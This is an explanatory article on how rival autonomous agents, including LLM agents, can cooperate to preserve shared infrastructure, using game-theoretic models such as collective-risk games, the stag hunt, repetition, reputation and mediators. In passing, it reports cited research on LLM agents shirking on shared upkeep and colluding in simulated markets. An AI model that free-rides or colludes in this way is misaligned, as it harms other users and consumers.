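# How rival autonomous agents can cooperate to preserve shared infrastructure without agreeing on goals

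## The problem: rivals who depend on the same system

Shared infrastructure is a system that several agents use and none can easily replace. Overuse, neglect or attack can make it fail for all of them. Examples include payment networks, irrigation canals, power grids and the Internet. The users of such a system often compete and may want quite different things from it, but each loses something if it stops working. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied how these users manage, or fail, to keep the system going. AI researchers have joined them more recently, as programs that act with little human supervision begin to interact on the same networks.

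An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a state or a program. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through tools or moves in a game. Words like "wants" and "competes" are convenient for describing such a program. They seem best read as describing a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming that the program understands or intends anything as a person would. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, uses similar words in this way.

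### Taking too much and giving too little

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (2009) sorts goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Food rates high only on the second property, and a weather forecast only on the first. A common-pool resource rates high on both. Her standard examples are fisheries, forests and groundwater basins.

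Ostrom treats both properties as matters of degree, which suits digital systems. One more user doesn't slow the others down when a server is half empty, but when it is full, every request delays someone else's.

Infrastructure also needs upkeep, and some users may free-ride, enjoying the shared benefit while leaving the work to others. If one user fixes a security hole, every user is safer, including those who contributed nothing. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns of the same problem among LLM agents, which it calls shirking. An agent may keep its own contribution small while it benefits from the work of the rest.

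Overuse and free-riding are both social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, all agents do better if all cooperate, but each agent either gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, or is at least tempted not to cooperate.

### Four agents and a server

Suppose four agents share a server that can handle 100 requests a minute. If the total load, L, is at most 100, the server answers every request. Above 100, it wastes capacity on requests it never completes and answers only 200 − L, divided among the agents in proportion to the requests each sent. Each agent wants as many answers as it can get.

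If each sends 25, the load is exactly 100 and each gets 25 answers. If one agent raises its rate to 40, the load rises to 115 and the server answers 85. That agent gets 40/115 of those, about 29.6, and the other three get about 18.5 each. It gains 4.6 answers a minute, while the other three together lose 19.6.

The others can do the same sum. If all four send 40, the load is 160, the server answers 40, and each agent gets 10. Going back to 25 alone does not help, because an agent that does so gets 25/145 of 55 answers, or about 9.5. The full set of possibilities looks like this:

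| How many of the other three send 40 | Answers for an agent that sends 25 | Answers for an agent that sends 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 29.6 |
| One | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Two | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Three | 9.5 | 10.0 |

In every row, an agent gets more answers by sending 40, but if all four agents do so, each gets 10 answers instead of the 25 it could have had.

When all four agents send 40, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. This makes the outcome stable, but it is still wasteful.

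The amount of waste depends on which rates the agents may choose. If they can pick only 25 or 40, all four sending 40 is an equilibrium. If they can pick any rate, it isn't, because an agent that drops alone from 40 to 35 gets slightly more answers, about 10.2 instead of 10. An agent that sends x requests, when all four send L in total, receives x(200/L − 1) answers. At its best rate the derivative with respect to x is zero, so 200/L − 1 − 200x/L² = 0. All four agents are alike, so x = L/4, and the equation gives L = 150. Each agent then sends 37.5 requests and gets 12.5 answers, which is more than the 10 it gets when all send 40 but only half of the 25 it would get if all sent 25.

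The numbers are invented, but engineers know this kind of problem. In the university lecture slides *Congestion Control*, Park plots a network's throughput against its load, and throughput falls once congestion sets in. Park then gives a two-user example. If both users hold back, each gets 5 megabits a second; if neither does, each gets 3; if only one holds back, that user gets 1 and the other gets 9.

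The problem can take a still simpler form among LLM agents. Reid and colleagues describe an organisation that gives a team of agents one pool of credits for an online service and refills it once a day. Each agent has its own task and no reason to save credits, so the credits run out early and every task stalls, even those of the agents that used few.

### Goals, interests and trust

Sharing goals, having an interest in the same outcome, and trusting one another are different things, though people who discuss cooperation often confuse them. The server example helps to distinguish them.

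In this example, two of the four agents check prices for rival shops, one collects weather data, and one backs up photographs. The four do not share a goal. Even the two price-checkers do not share one, although both are after the same customers. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) rule out such cases in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, because two agents that want the same prize have opposed interests when only one can win it. To share a goal, they would have to rank every outcome identically, as teammates do when they win or lose together.

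The four agents do have an interest in the same outcome. Counting only its own answers, each prefers that all four send 25 rather than 40. None needs to know what the others use the server for, let alone approve of it. Hammond and colleagues give an everyday example of two self-driving cars on one road. Each may want to get ahead, but a crash would harm both far more than either could gain by overtaking riskily.

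An agent trusts the others if it is willing to rely on them to hold back when it cannot make them do so. Suppose no agent on this server trusts the others, perhaps because the shops have broken promises to each other before. The operator now offers to cap every agent at 25 requests a minute. Each of the four agents does better under the cap than with no limits, so each has reason to accept it even without believing the others' promises, as long as it believes the cap will work. The cap is a cooperation mechanism, a change to the rules of interaction that puts cooperation in each agent's interest without changing what the agents want.

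In this example, trust would not be enough without a cap. An agent that is certain the other three will send 25 still gets more by sending 40, as the top row of the table shows. Trust matters most where an agent would cooperate if it could be sure the others would too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind. The driver would let them pass if they could commit to not taking the space. A believable promise solves that problem, but on the server, a promise to hold back gives the other agents a better opportunity to cheat.

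Rivals can also have no common interest. Suppose one shop's agent cares only about getting more answers than the other shop's agent. The difference between them is zero whether everyone sends 25 or everyone sends 40, so that agent has no reason to prefer a healthy server to a wrecked one. Dafoe and colleagues call this pure conflicting interest, at the opposite extreme from pure common interest, with mixed motives in between. They think pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and only the ranking of outcomes counts, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This is weak evidence about real rivalries, because the games are abstract and "some" common interest can be very little. Their stronger argument is that once there is a third player, at least two of the players will usually have something to gain by working together,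 even if only against the third.

### Teamwork, altruism and collusion

Cooperation among the four agents differs from teamwork. If one company owned all four and cared only about the total number of answers, the temptation would disappear, because an agent that went from 25 to 40 would cut the total from 100 to 85. Pure teamwork is rarer than it looks. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of footballers, who all want their side to win but have mixed motives because each would also like to score the goal.

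A common goal doesn't guarantee success either. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to make way for emergency vehicles. One learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other learned the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while untrained copies failed in 2 of 40. The researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting conventions, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens on roads. But it shows that agents with the same goal can still get in each other's way, which is a problem of coordination and has little to do with temptation.

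Altruism means caring about others' payoffs, and a fairly small amount would be enough to hold the server at 25 each. The first agent to defect gains 4.6 answers while the others together lose 19.6, so an agent that valued others' answers at a quarter of its own would not defect. Cooperation is harder when that weight is zero, which is the case that matters for rivals. Dafoe and colleagues likewise take agents' preferences as given and look for joint gains among them, leaving other fields to study how to change an AI system's preferences.

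Collusion is cooperation among rivals that benefits them at the expense of outsiders, and it can look exactly like care for a common resource. Suppose the four agents resell the server's answers and agree to send only 15 requests each, so that answers stay scarce and expensive. The server runs well, but customers pay more. Reid and colleagues point out that the organisation behind a colluding agent usually gains, while consumers and the market bear the cost. Researchers have already produced such behaviour among LLM agents in simulated markets. We can distinguish collusion from care for the resource by asking who is harmed, but the answer is not always clear. Four established users who cap themselves at 25 requests each and refuse to admit a fifth are protecting both the server and their own position.

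### Hardin's commons

The pessimistic starting point for this subject is "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 essay by the American ecologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman goes on adding animals until the pasture is ruined. William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, had used the same reasoning in 1832 to explain why cattle on English commons were so stunted, as Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* recounts. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail. He favored private property or coercion that people agree to impose on themselves, and Ostrom later replied that many communities had worked out arrangements of their own. Hardin's reasoning is sound for the pasture he describes, and it also applies to the server, but how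 many real systems resemble that pasture is still an open question.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Game theorists can work out what agents would do if they had certain payoffs and pursued them consistently. Ostrom explains that they must first specify who the actors are, what each can do and know, how their actions lead to outcomes, and what those outcomes are worth to them. She thinks most real settings are too complex to specify this way. A proof cannot establish that an actual firm or state has the payoffs in the model, and in the server example the outcome can depend on a detail as small as which rates are allowed. Political theorists ask whether peace that rests on advantage alone can last once the advantage shifts. They can expose a bad assumption but cannot determine how often it fails in practice.

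Laboratory experimenters can change one condition at a time and watch what people do. Ostrom and her colleagues used this method to show that isolated, anonymous participants take too much from a common pool and that simply letting them talk reduces the damage. The participants are people in an artificial setting with modest stakes, so applying the results to states or software relies on analogy. Field researchers observe users whose livelihoods depend on the resource, sometimes over generations. They can show that an arrangement lasted, but it is much harder for them to show which part of it made it last, since they cannot rerun the same case under different rules.

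Simulations with LLM agents are easy to repeat, and a researcher can change a single sentence of the instructions and look for the effect. It is unclear how far the results carry over to agents in use, and Hammond and colleagues call for studies of this. Reid and colleagues add that when an organisation tests its agents against stand-ins for other people's agents, the results depend strongly on how it imagined those agents. An LLM agent may also drain a resource because its instructions never mentioned preserving it, so a collapse in a simulation is not necessarily evidence of self-interest.

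Engineers can test working computer systems to measure whether a particular protocol survives a greedy or hostile user, but they learn less about whether rival owners would agree to install it. Case reports on AI developers and states cover some of the parties whose cooperation would matter most. However, the cases are few, nobody can rerun them, and much of what outsiders know comes from the parties themselves. Such reports can show that rivals cooperated on a particular matter, but seldom why they did or whether they would do so again with more to lose.

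## Game theory: how the risk of collapse changes incentives

The server that the four agents share gets worse gradually as the load rises above 100. Suppose instead that it crashes as soon as the load passes 100 and answers nobody. An agent that goes from 25 requests to 40 while the others stay at 25 now gets nothing, where before it got 29.6 answers. It no longer has a reason to send more, although the agents' goals haven't changed. But if one agent is sending 40, the server is down whether the others send 25 or 40, so none of them gains by holding back. All four sending 25 is a Nash equilibrium, and so is all four sending 40.

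A threshold is the level of joint effort or joint use at which a shared system goes from working to failing. When the threshold is sharp and the loss beyond it is large, a social dilemma can become a coordination problem, in which each agent wants to do its part as long as enough others do theirs. The economist Scott Barrett makes this argument about states and greenhouse gases in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). The loss from crossing the threshold deters cheating, so nobody has to organise a punishment. He thinks the same reasoning could apply to satellites in low orbit, where enough debris would set off a chain of collisions and make the orbit unusable for everyone.

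### The rules of the collective-risk game

The standard model of this situation is the collective-risk game, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what the others paid. Payments are never refunded. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a single draw for the whole group decides whether all six lose what they have left, which happens with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 a round.

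For shared infrastructure, the 40 units could represent each user's budget and the 120 units the cost of the repairs the system needs. Users who skimp on repairs save money, but with probability p the system fails and they lose those savings.

### Which outcomes are stable

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, work out the equilibria of this game as a benchmark for testing language models. Let x be the total one player pays over the game and X the total in the pool. The player expects to keep 40 − x if X is at least 120, and (1 − p)(40 − x) otherwise. If p is below 1, three outcomes are possible for the pool.

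If the total paid ends below 120 units, anyone who paid something would have done better to pay nothing, because the target would still be missed and they would have more to keep if the lottery went well. So the only possible equilibrium that misses the target is the one where nobody pays. This is an equilibrium because a single player can add at most 40 units, which is not enough to reach 120.

If the pool ends above 120, it holds at least 122, since all payments are even. Some player could then pay 2 less and the group would still meet the target, so this outcome can't be an equilibrium.

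That leaves a pool of exactly 120. A player gains nothing by paying more than x. If it pays less, the group misses the target, so its best alternative is to pay nothing and expect to keep (1 − p) × 40. Paying x is at least as good if 40 − x ≥ (1 − p) × 40, which simplifies to x ≤ 40p. Six players will therefore pay at most 240p in total, which reaches 120 only if p is at least 1/2.

When p is 0.9, a player that contributes its 20 units keeps 20 for certain, while one that contributes nothing expects to keep 0.1 × 40 = 4. A player would therefore contribute up to 36 units if the target depended on it. When p is 0.3, a player that contributes nothing expects to keep 0.7 × 40 = 28, so nobody would contribute more than 12 units. Six players would then raise at most 72, and the group will not reach the target. The six players together also do better by keeping their money and taking the risk,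 so missing the target isn't a failure of cooperation.

Huynh and colleagues also prove that spreading the payments over ten rounds does not change these totals. A player who never pays can still expect at least (1 − p) × 40, so the limit of 40p still holds. They do not claim that every such plan would still make sense after somebody unexpectedly skipped a payment. When p = 1, a missed target leaves everyone with nothing however much they paid, so players in a failing group no longer gain by stopping, and more outcomes are equilibria.

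### Mutual expectation and the stag hunt

With p at 0.9, the group has a good equilibrium worth 20 to each player and a bad one worth 4. Everyone prefers the good one, but they may still fail to reach it.

Game theorists usually explain the difficulty with the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other runs after a hare gets nothing. Each hunter will therefore do whatever they expect the other to do. Doubting the other hunter, or suspecting that the other has doubts, is enough to make a hunter leave, even one who is neither greedy nor hostile.

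The collective-risk game has the same structure if we let each player choose only between paying 20 and paying nothing. The group then meets the target only if all six pay. A player that pays nothing expects (1 − p) × 40 whatever the others do, which corresponds to the hare. A player that pays gets 20 if the other five pay too, and otherwise expects only (1 − p) × 20. If q is the probability it gives to all five paying, then paying is worthwhile when

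20q + 20(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 40(1 − p),

which simplifies to q ≥ (1 − p)/p.

| p | Pays 20, target met | Pays 20, target missed | Pays nothing | Confidence needed that all five others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 14 | 28 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 0.6 | 20 | 8 | 16 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 11% |

At p = 0.6, the cooperative equilibrium exists but looks fragile, because a player has to be at least two-thirds sure that all five others will cooperate before it makes sense to join them. A higher risk of collapse lowers the confidence a player needs.

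Group size also matters. Suppose that each of the other players contributes independently with the same probability. At p = 0.9 and with five others, 11% confidence in the whole group means about 64% confidence in each member. With 99 others and a target that needs all 100 players to contribute, it means about 98%. A large network whose survival depended on every user would therefore be in trouble. Most large networks don't, but their users may then reasonably think that their own restraint makes no difference. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes a more hopeful case, in which a few very large emitters, such as China and the United States, know that their cooperation is necessary.

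Talking can help here much more than in an ordinary social dilemma, because a player that believes the others will pay also wants to pay. Barrett shows how a treaty could hold the group at the good equilibrium, using a simplified game with one round and payments of any size. Six states sign a treaty to pay 20 each. If one withdraws, the other five cut their total to 84, or 16.8 each. The state that left can then pay the missing 36, which leaves it with 4, or pay nothing, which also gives it an expected 4. It would have kept 20 inside the treaty, so it has no reason to leave. The weak point is the assumption that the five can commit to 84 and that the sixth will then fill the gap, even though its expected payoff is the same if it lets everyone fail.

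### Why paying less than the others still earns more

The good equilibrium can be unfair. Any division of the 120 units is stable as long as nobody contributes more than 40p. At p = 0.9, three players could contribute 36 each, one could contribute 12, and two could contribute nothing. The two free-riders each keep all 40 of their units. Each player that contributes 36 keeps 4, which is what it would expect to keep if it stopped contributing, so it gains nothing by stopping. The players all want the pool filled, but each prefers that others fill it.

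Huynh and colleagues prove that when p is below 1, a player that contributes less always has a higher expected payoff than a player in the same group that contributes more, whether or not the group meets the target. All six players face the same pool and the same lottery, so any two of them differ only in what they contributed. If the group meets the target, a player that contributed 4 units less than another ends up 4 units ahead. If the group misses it, the expected lead is (1 − p) × 4 units.

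This doesn't make cutting one's payment profitable. Suppose all six players are paying 20 at p = 0.9, and one cuts its total to 18. The pool then misses the target by 2 units, so that player's expected payoff is 2.2 and everyone else's is 2.0. It is 0.2 ahead of them but 17.8 worse off than if it had paid its share. A player that only wants to maximise its own payoff will not make this cut, but a rival that only wants to beat the others will. A population of agents that copies whichever member of each group did best might also do so.

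A yes-or-no version of the game makes it easier to see the contest over who contributes. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each player either contributes 1 unit or keeps it, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half contribute. With four players, two contributors are enough. They get 2 units each, and the two free-riders get 3 each. A contributor that stops gets only 1, so the arrangement is stable, but each contributor would like to swap places with a free-rider. If players wait for others to step in, the group may fall one contributor short. This is the worst outcome for the group as a whole, because one player has contributed and nobody has benefited. Willis and colleagues have in mind AI assistants that share an online service with a limit on requests and can't negotiate with one another. Such assistants couldn't easily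 settle who should hold back.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

So far the players have known that the target is exactly 120. The operator of a real server may know its limit from load tests, but nobody knows exactly how much debris an orbit can hold. Barrett argues that uncertainty about the limit harms cooperation far more than uncertainty about how bad a collapse would be.

Uncertainty about how much damage a collapse would do matters little, at least in theory. Players who care only about average results can treat an uncertain loss as a certain loss of the same expected value. The collective-risk game already works like this, because players don't know whether they will lose anything if they miss the target. Barrett's example is the Millennium Bug, where everyone knew that computers might fail when the year changed to 2000, but not how much would break.

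An uncertain threshold can weaken the incentive to contribute. If the players know that the threshold is 120 units and the pool holds exactly 120, a player who withholds one unit makes failure certain. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, withholding one unit makes failure only slightly more likely. The player keeps the whole unit, and the others bear most of the added risk.

Here is how this works out in the collective-risk game. Keep p at 0.9, allow payments of any size, and let the threshold be equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 140. Its average is still 120. If the pool holds X, between 100 and 140, the chance of missing the threshold is (140 − X)/40. The chance that a player keeps its savings is therefore

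1 − 0.9 × (140 − X)/40 = 0.0225X − 2.15,

and a player that pays x expects

(40 − x)(0.0225X − 2.15).

Paying one more unit has a cost and a benefit. The cost is the unit itself, which the player would have kept with probability 0.0225X − 2.15. The benefit is an extra 0.0225 chance of keeping the other 40 − x units. At the best payment the two are equal. In a symmetric equilibrium all six pay the same, so X = 6x, and

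0.0225(40 − x) = 0.135x − 2.15.

This gives 3.05 = 0.1575x, so x is about 19.4.

The pool then holds about 116.2. The chance of missing the threshold is (140 − 116.2)/40, or about 59.5%, and the chance of keeping one's savings is about 46.4%. Each player has about 20.6 units left, so its expected payoff is about 9.6. A player can't raise this by changing its own payment. While the pool is between 100 and 140, the player's expected payoff peaks once, at a payment of 19.4. If one player pays nothing, the pool drops to 96.8, the group certainly misses the threshold, and that player's expected payoff is only 4.

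The players could have removed the danger completely by contributing a total of 140 units, the highest possible threshold. An equal share would have been 23.3 units each, leaving each player with 16.7 for certain.

| Threshold | Each player pays | Chance of missing the threshold | Expected payoff | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 120 | 20 | 0% | 20.0 | Yes |
| Between 100 and 140 | 23.3 | 0% | 16.7 | No |
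| Between 100 and 140 | 19.4 | 59.5% | 9.6 | Yes |
| Between 100 and 140 | 0 | 100% | 4.0 | Yes |

The equilibrium payment falls only slightly, from 20 to 19.4, but the expected payoff falls by more than half. The safe plan fails because each player gains by leaving it. If the other five pay 23.3, the sixth does best by paying only about 9.4. This raises the risk of missing the threshold to about 35%, but it also raises the sixth player's expected payoff from 16.7 to 21.0, while each of the others' falls to 11.5.

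Narrowing the uncertainty about the threshold can make the safe plan stable again. Suppose the range is w units wide and still centred on 120. To be safe, each player must pay 20 + w/12. A player who pays one unit less saves that unit but faces an expected loss of about 0.9/w times their remaining savings. The safe plan is stable if this loss is at least 1, which requires w ≤ 16.7. It is therefore stable for six players who know that the threshold lies between 112 and 128, but not if they know only that it lies between 100 and 140.

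In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) derive a similar dividing line for a game in which ten players buy chips to avoid losing 15 euros each. The number of chips needed is uncertain and falls within a range of width w. Buying one chip fewer saves a player a net 95 cents but adds 15/w euros to the player's expected loss, so holding back becomes profitable once w exceeds 15.8 chips. Students who played the game behaved very differently above and below that value.

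Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, give a more general account. They look at how the risk of loss falls as the group pays more, and find that a larger group needs a steeper fall to support cooperation. With five players and one smooth risk curve, the group did best when each player paid 72% of their money, but the equilibrium payment was only 44%. With a curve twice as steep, the figures were 64% and 63%, so a nearly sharp threshold may be enough to bring the equilibrium close to what is best for the group.

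They also consider a risk of loss that falls linearly, from certain loss when nobody pays to no loss when everybody pays everything. For six players with 40 units each, their formula gives an equilibrium payment of 40/7, or about 5.7, per player and an expected payoff of 4.9. If each paid 20, the expected payoff would be 10. Players do better than in the linear equilibrium when they face an uncertain threshold between 100 and 140, so even an uncertain threshold can be more useful than a gradual decline in risk. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports the same ordering in experiments with people.

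Barrett jokes that states could solve the problem by building a machine that sets off a catastrophe at a specified level of emissions. The idea is less absurd for a server. An operator could announce that it will cut everyone off for an hour if the load passes 100, which would replace a vague threshold with a sharp, known one, provided the users believed the operator would do it.

### What the model assumes

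The calculations assume that players are risk-neutral, caring only about the average amount they end up with, but many people and organisations would accept a lower average to avoid a large loss. For example, a player might value money by its square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. At p = 0.3, paying leaves this player with 20 for certain, which is worth √20, or 4.47. Not paying gives a 70% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 0.7 × √40, or 4.43. This player prefers to pay, although a risk-neutral player would not. Huynh and colleagues show that a strong enough dislike of risk could justify paying even at p = 0.1. The limit of 1/2 therefore applies to risk-neutral players and may be too high for cautious ones.

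The model also assumes that every player knows the correct value of p. The theory in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) allows for players who do not know the odds of a loss and fear the worst. It predicts that these players pay more in equilibrium, but people in the paper's experiment did not pay more.

The game also assumes equal stakes. Suppose that three players face p = 0.9 and the other three only p = 0.3, perhaps because they have backups elsewhere. The first three will contribute at most 36 units each and the others at most 12. The total of 144 still covers the target, but an equal split no longer works. If the less exposed players contribute 12 each, the more exposed must contribute 28 each. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) tested simple learning programs that faced unequal risks. The high-risk programs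 contributed more, but not enough to make up for what the low-risk programs withheld, and groups reached the target less often. The game also assumes that a collapse harms everyone, but a player that would lose nothing has a limit of zero and will not contribute.

In the collective-risk game, effort has no value except to prevent the collapse. This is unusually favorable to cooperation, because whenever meeting a known target is best for the group, it is also an equilibrium. Barrett's model adds a smaller benefit to every country from each unit of effort. In one example, 20 countries must together supply 600 units of effort to avoid a catastrophe. Avoiding it is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50. But a country doing its share of 30 can cut its effort to 1 and save 449.5 in costs, while giving up only 29 in smaller benefits. It gains 420.5 before counting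 the catastrophe, so self-interest keeps it at 30 only if its loss from the catastrophe would be at least that large. If the loss is between 50 and 420.5, each country gains by doing less than its share, even though all of them know exactly where the threshold is and would be better off avoiding the catastrophe.

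## Game theory: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Many shared systems have no sharp, known threshold to deter cheating, so selfish users need another reason to hold back. Several changes to the rules of interaction can give them one.

Suppose two rival companies each run half of a network that both depend on. A company cooperates if it maintains its half properly and defects if it skimps. The payoffs, with company A's first, are:

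| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting raises a company's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, whatever the other company does. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives them 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs to compare repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. All four leave the players free to act as they did before, and none adds to the total payoff. The cap on the four-agent server, by contrast, removes an option, and somebody must have the power to impose it. Rival firms and states often have nobody above them with that power.

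### Repetition and the folk theorem

Suppose the companies face the same choice repeatedly, and after each round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. To sustain cooperation, the companies must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning would lead them to defect in every earlier round.

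Let both companies follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Each cooperates until somebody defects, and from the next round on it defects for good. If neither ever defects, each expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A company that defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one, so it expects 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

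which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so the companies must expect at least one more round on average. The punishment is also credible. Once one company has switched to defecting, the other can do no better than defect as well.

The minimum continuation probability depends on the payoffs. On the four-agent server, where agents send either 25 or 40 requests, a defector gains only 4.6 answers once and then gets 10 a round instead of 25. A continuation probability of about 0.23 is enough to sustain cooperation.

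The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if the players are likely enough to meet again, repeated play can support almost any average payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In this game that lowest payoff is 1, which a company can always secure by defecting.

"Almost any" includes lopsided deals. Suppose A always cooperates, while B repeatedly cooperates for two rounds and then defects for one. A averages 4/3 a round and B averages 7/3. A would prefer an equal deal, but 4/3 is still better than the 1 it would get if cooperation broke down. This arrangement is an equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.83. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, for any δ.

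### What monitoring is worth

So far each company has seen what the other did before the next round began. Skimped maintenance can stay hidden for much longer. Suppose a defector collects 3 in each of k rounds before the other company notices and starts to punish it. It then expects

3(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ).

This is at most 2/(1 − δ) when 3 − 2δᵏ ≤ 2, so δᵏ must be at least 1/2, and δ at least 2 to the power of −1/k. Since δᵏ is the chance that the game lasts another k rounds, cooperation requires at least a 50% chance that the companies will still be dealing with each other when the cheating is discovered.

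| Rounds of cheating before punishment starts | Minimum continuation probability | Average length of such a relationship, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 14.9 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 43.8 |

Faster monitoring can therefore make up for a shorter relationship. If a round is a day and the companies expect to share the network for 30 days on average, a company gains from cheating only if it can hide it for at least 21 days. Two rivals that may stop sharing the network next month could still cooperate if each can inspect the other's half every week.

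### Punishing the innocent

Monitoring can also raise false alarms. A network may slow down because one company skimped or because a cable failed, and the other company may be unable to tell which. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel whose members see the market price but not how much each of them sells. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold more than agreed, or that customers bought less. In their model, the members respond to a low enough price by competing hard for a fixed period and then returning to the agreement. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The members have to fight them even though each can work out that nobody cheated, because otherwise a member could cheat and blame the low price on weak demand.

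In the two-company example, let δ be 0.99, so that the relationship lasts 100 rounds on average. Suppose real defection always raises an alarm, but so do 5% of the rounds in which both companies cooperated. Under grim trigger, cooperation survives from one round to the next with probability 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. This is well above 1/2, so neither company gains by defecting. But the first false alarm ends cooperation for good, so the companies can expect only about 17 cooperative rounds out of 100.

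They do much better if they forgive. Suppose an alarm leads to two rounds of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. A company that defects then gains 1 and loses about 1.7 in expected later payoffs, so it still does worse by defecting, and the companies can now expect about 91 cooperative rounds. A single round of punishment would be too lenient, because the defector would lose only about 0.9. With noisy monitoring, the best punishment is about the shortest that still deters defection, and to find that length the companies need a fairly good idea of how often their alarms are wrong.

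### Reputation, and who pays for punishing

Repetition supports cooperation between partners who keep meeting. In a large network, a company may deal with a different partner each time, so a cheated partner may never get the chance to retaliate. Someone else has to punish the cheater, which requires a record of how each company has behaved.

First-order information covers only what the current partner did in the past, which creates a problem for anyone who punishes. Suppose a company with a clean record meets a known cheat and expects it to defect. If the company defects too, it gets 1 now and 1 in every later round, because future partners see the defection but not the reason for it, and treat the company as a cheat. If it cooperates, it gets 0 now and 2 in every later round. It does at least as well by cooperating whenever δ is at least 1/2. This is the same range in which fear of a bad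 record was supposed to keep everyone honest, so the threat to punish is not credible.

Higher-order information also includes whom the partner was dealing with and how that other company had behaved before. Companies can then follow a rule called Standing, under which every company starts out labelled good. A company becomes bad if it defects against a good partner, but keeps its label if it defects against a bad one. Good companies cooperate with each other and defect against bad ones. A company that cheats once gains 1 and then gets 1 a round instead of 2, so the minimum δ is again 1/2. Companies no longer lose anything by punishing, because a company that defects against a cheat gets 1 rather than 0 and stays good.

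Tewolde and colleagues prove that this rule works when everyone can see the whole chain of records. For the simpler record, which shows only the partner's own past games, they prove a weaker result that allows threats nobody would want to carry out. Based on the experiments they cite, people still seem to manage with first-order rules.

The payoffs in this example favor punishers. A real company that cuts off a cheating partner may lose useful traffic, and a company that leaves the punishing to others then free-rides on them. Standing also requires everyone to judge every dispute the same way. If A and B each claim that the other defected first, and half the network believes A, companies on the two sides will soon punish each other. A program that can return under a new name escapes its record unless newcomers have to earn their good label.

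### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator works even if the companies meet only once. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable party that offers to act on the players' behalf, following a plan fixed in advance. Players can decline the offer and act for themselves.

For the two companies, the mediator announces that it will cooperate on behalf of both if both delegate. If only one delegates, it will defect on that company's behalf. A company now has three options, with these payoffs:

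| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the other company delegates, a company earns 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so both delegating is a Nash equilibrium. Delegating is also never worse than defecting, because the mediator defects for a company whose rival does not delegate. A company can therefore delegate without any confidence in its rival, unlike a hunter who waits for the stag, who needs some confidence in the other hunter.

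Delegating requires confidence in the mediator. Suppose the rival delegates, and the mediator keeps to its plan with probability r but otherwise favours the rival, leaving the company with 0. Delegating then earns the company 2r on average, against 1 for defecting, so it should delegate only if it thinks the mediator will keep to the plan at least half the time. If betrayal led to larger losses, the company would need to be more confident.

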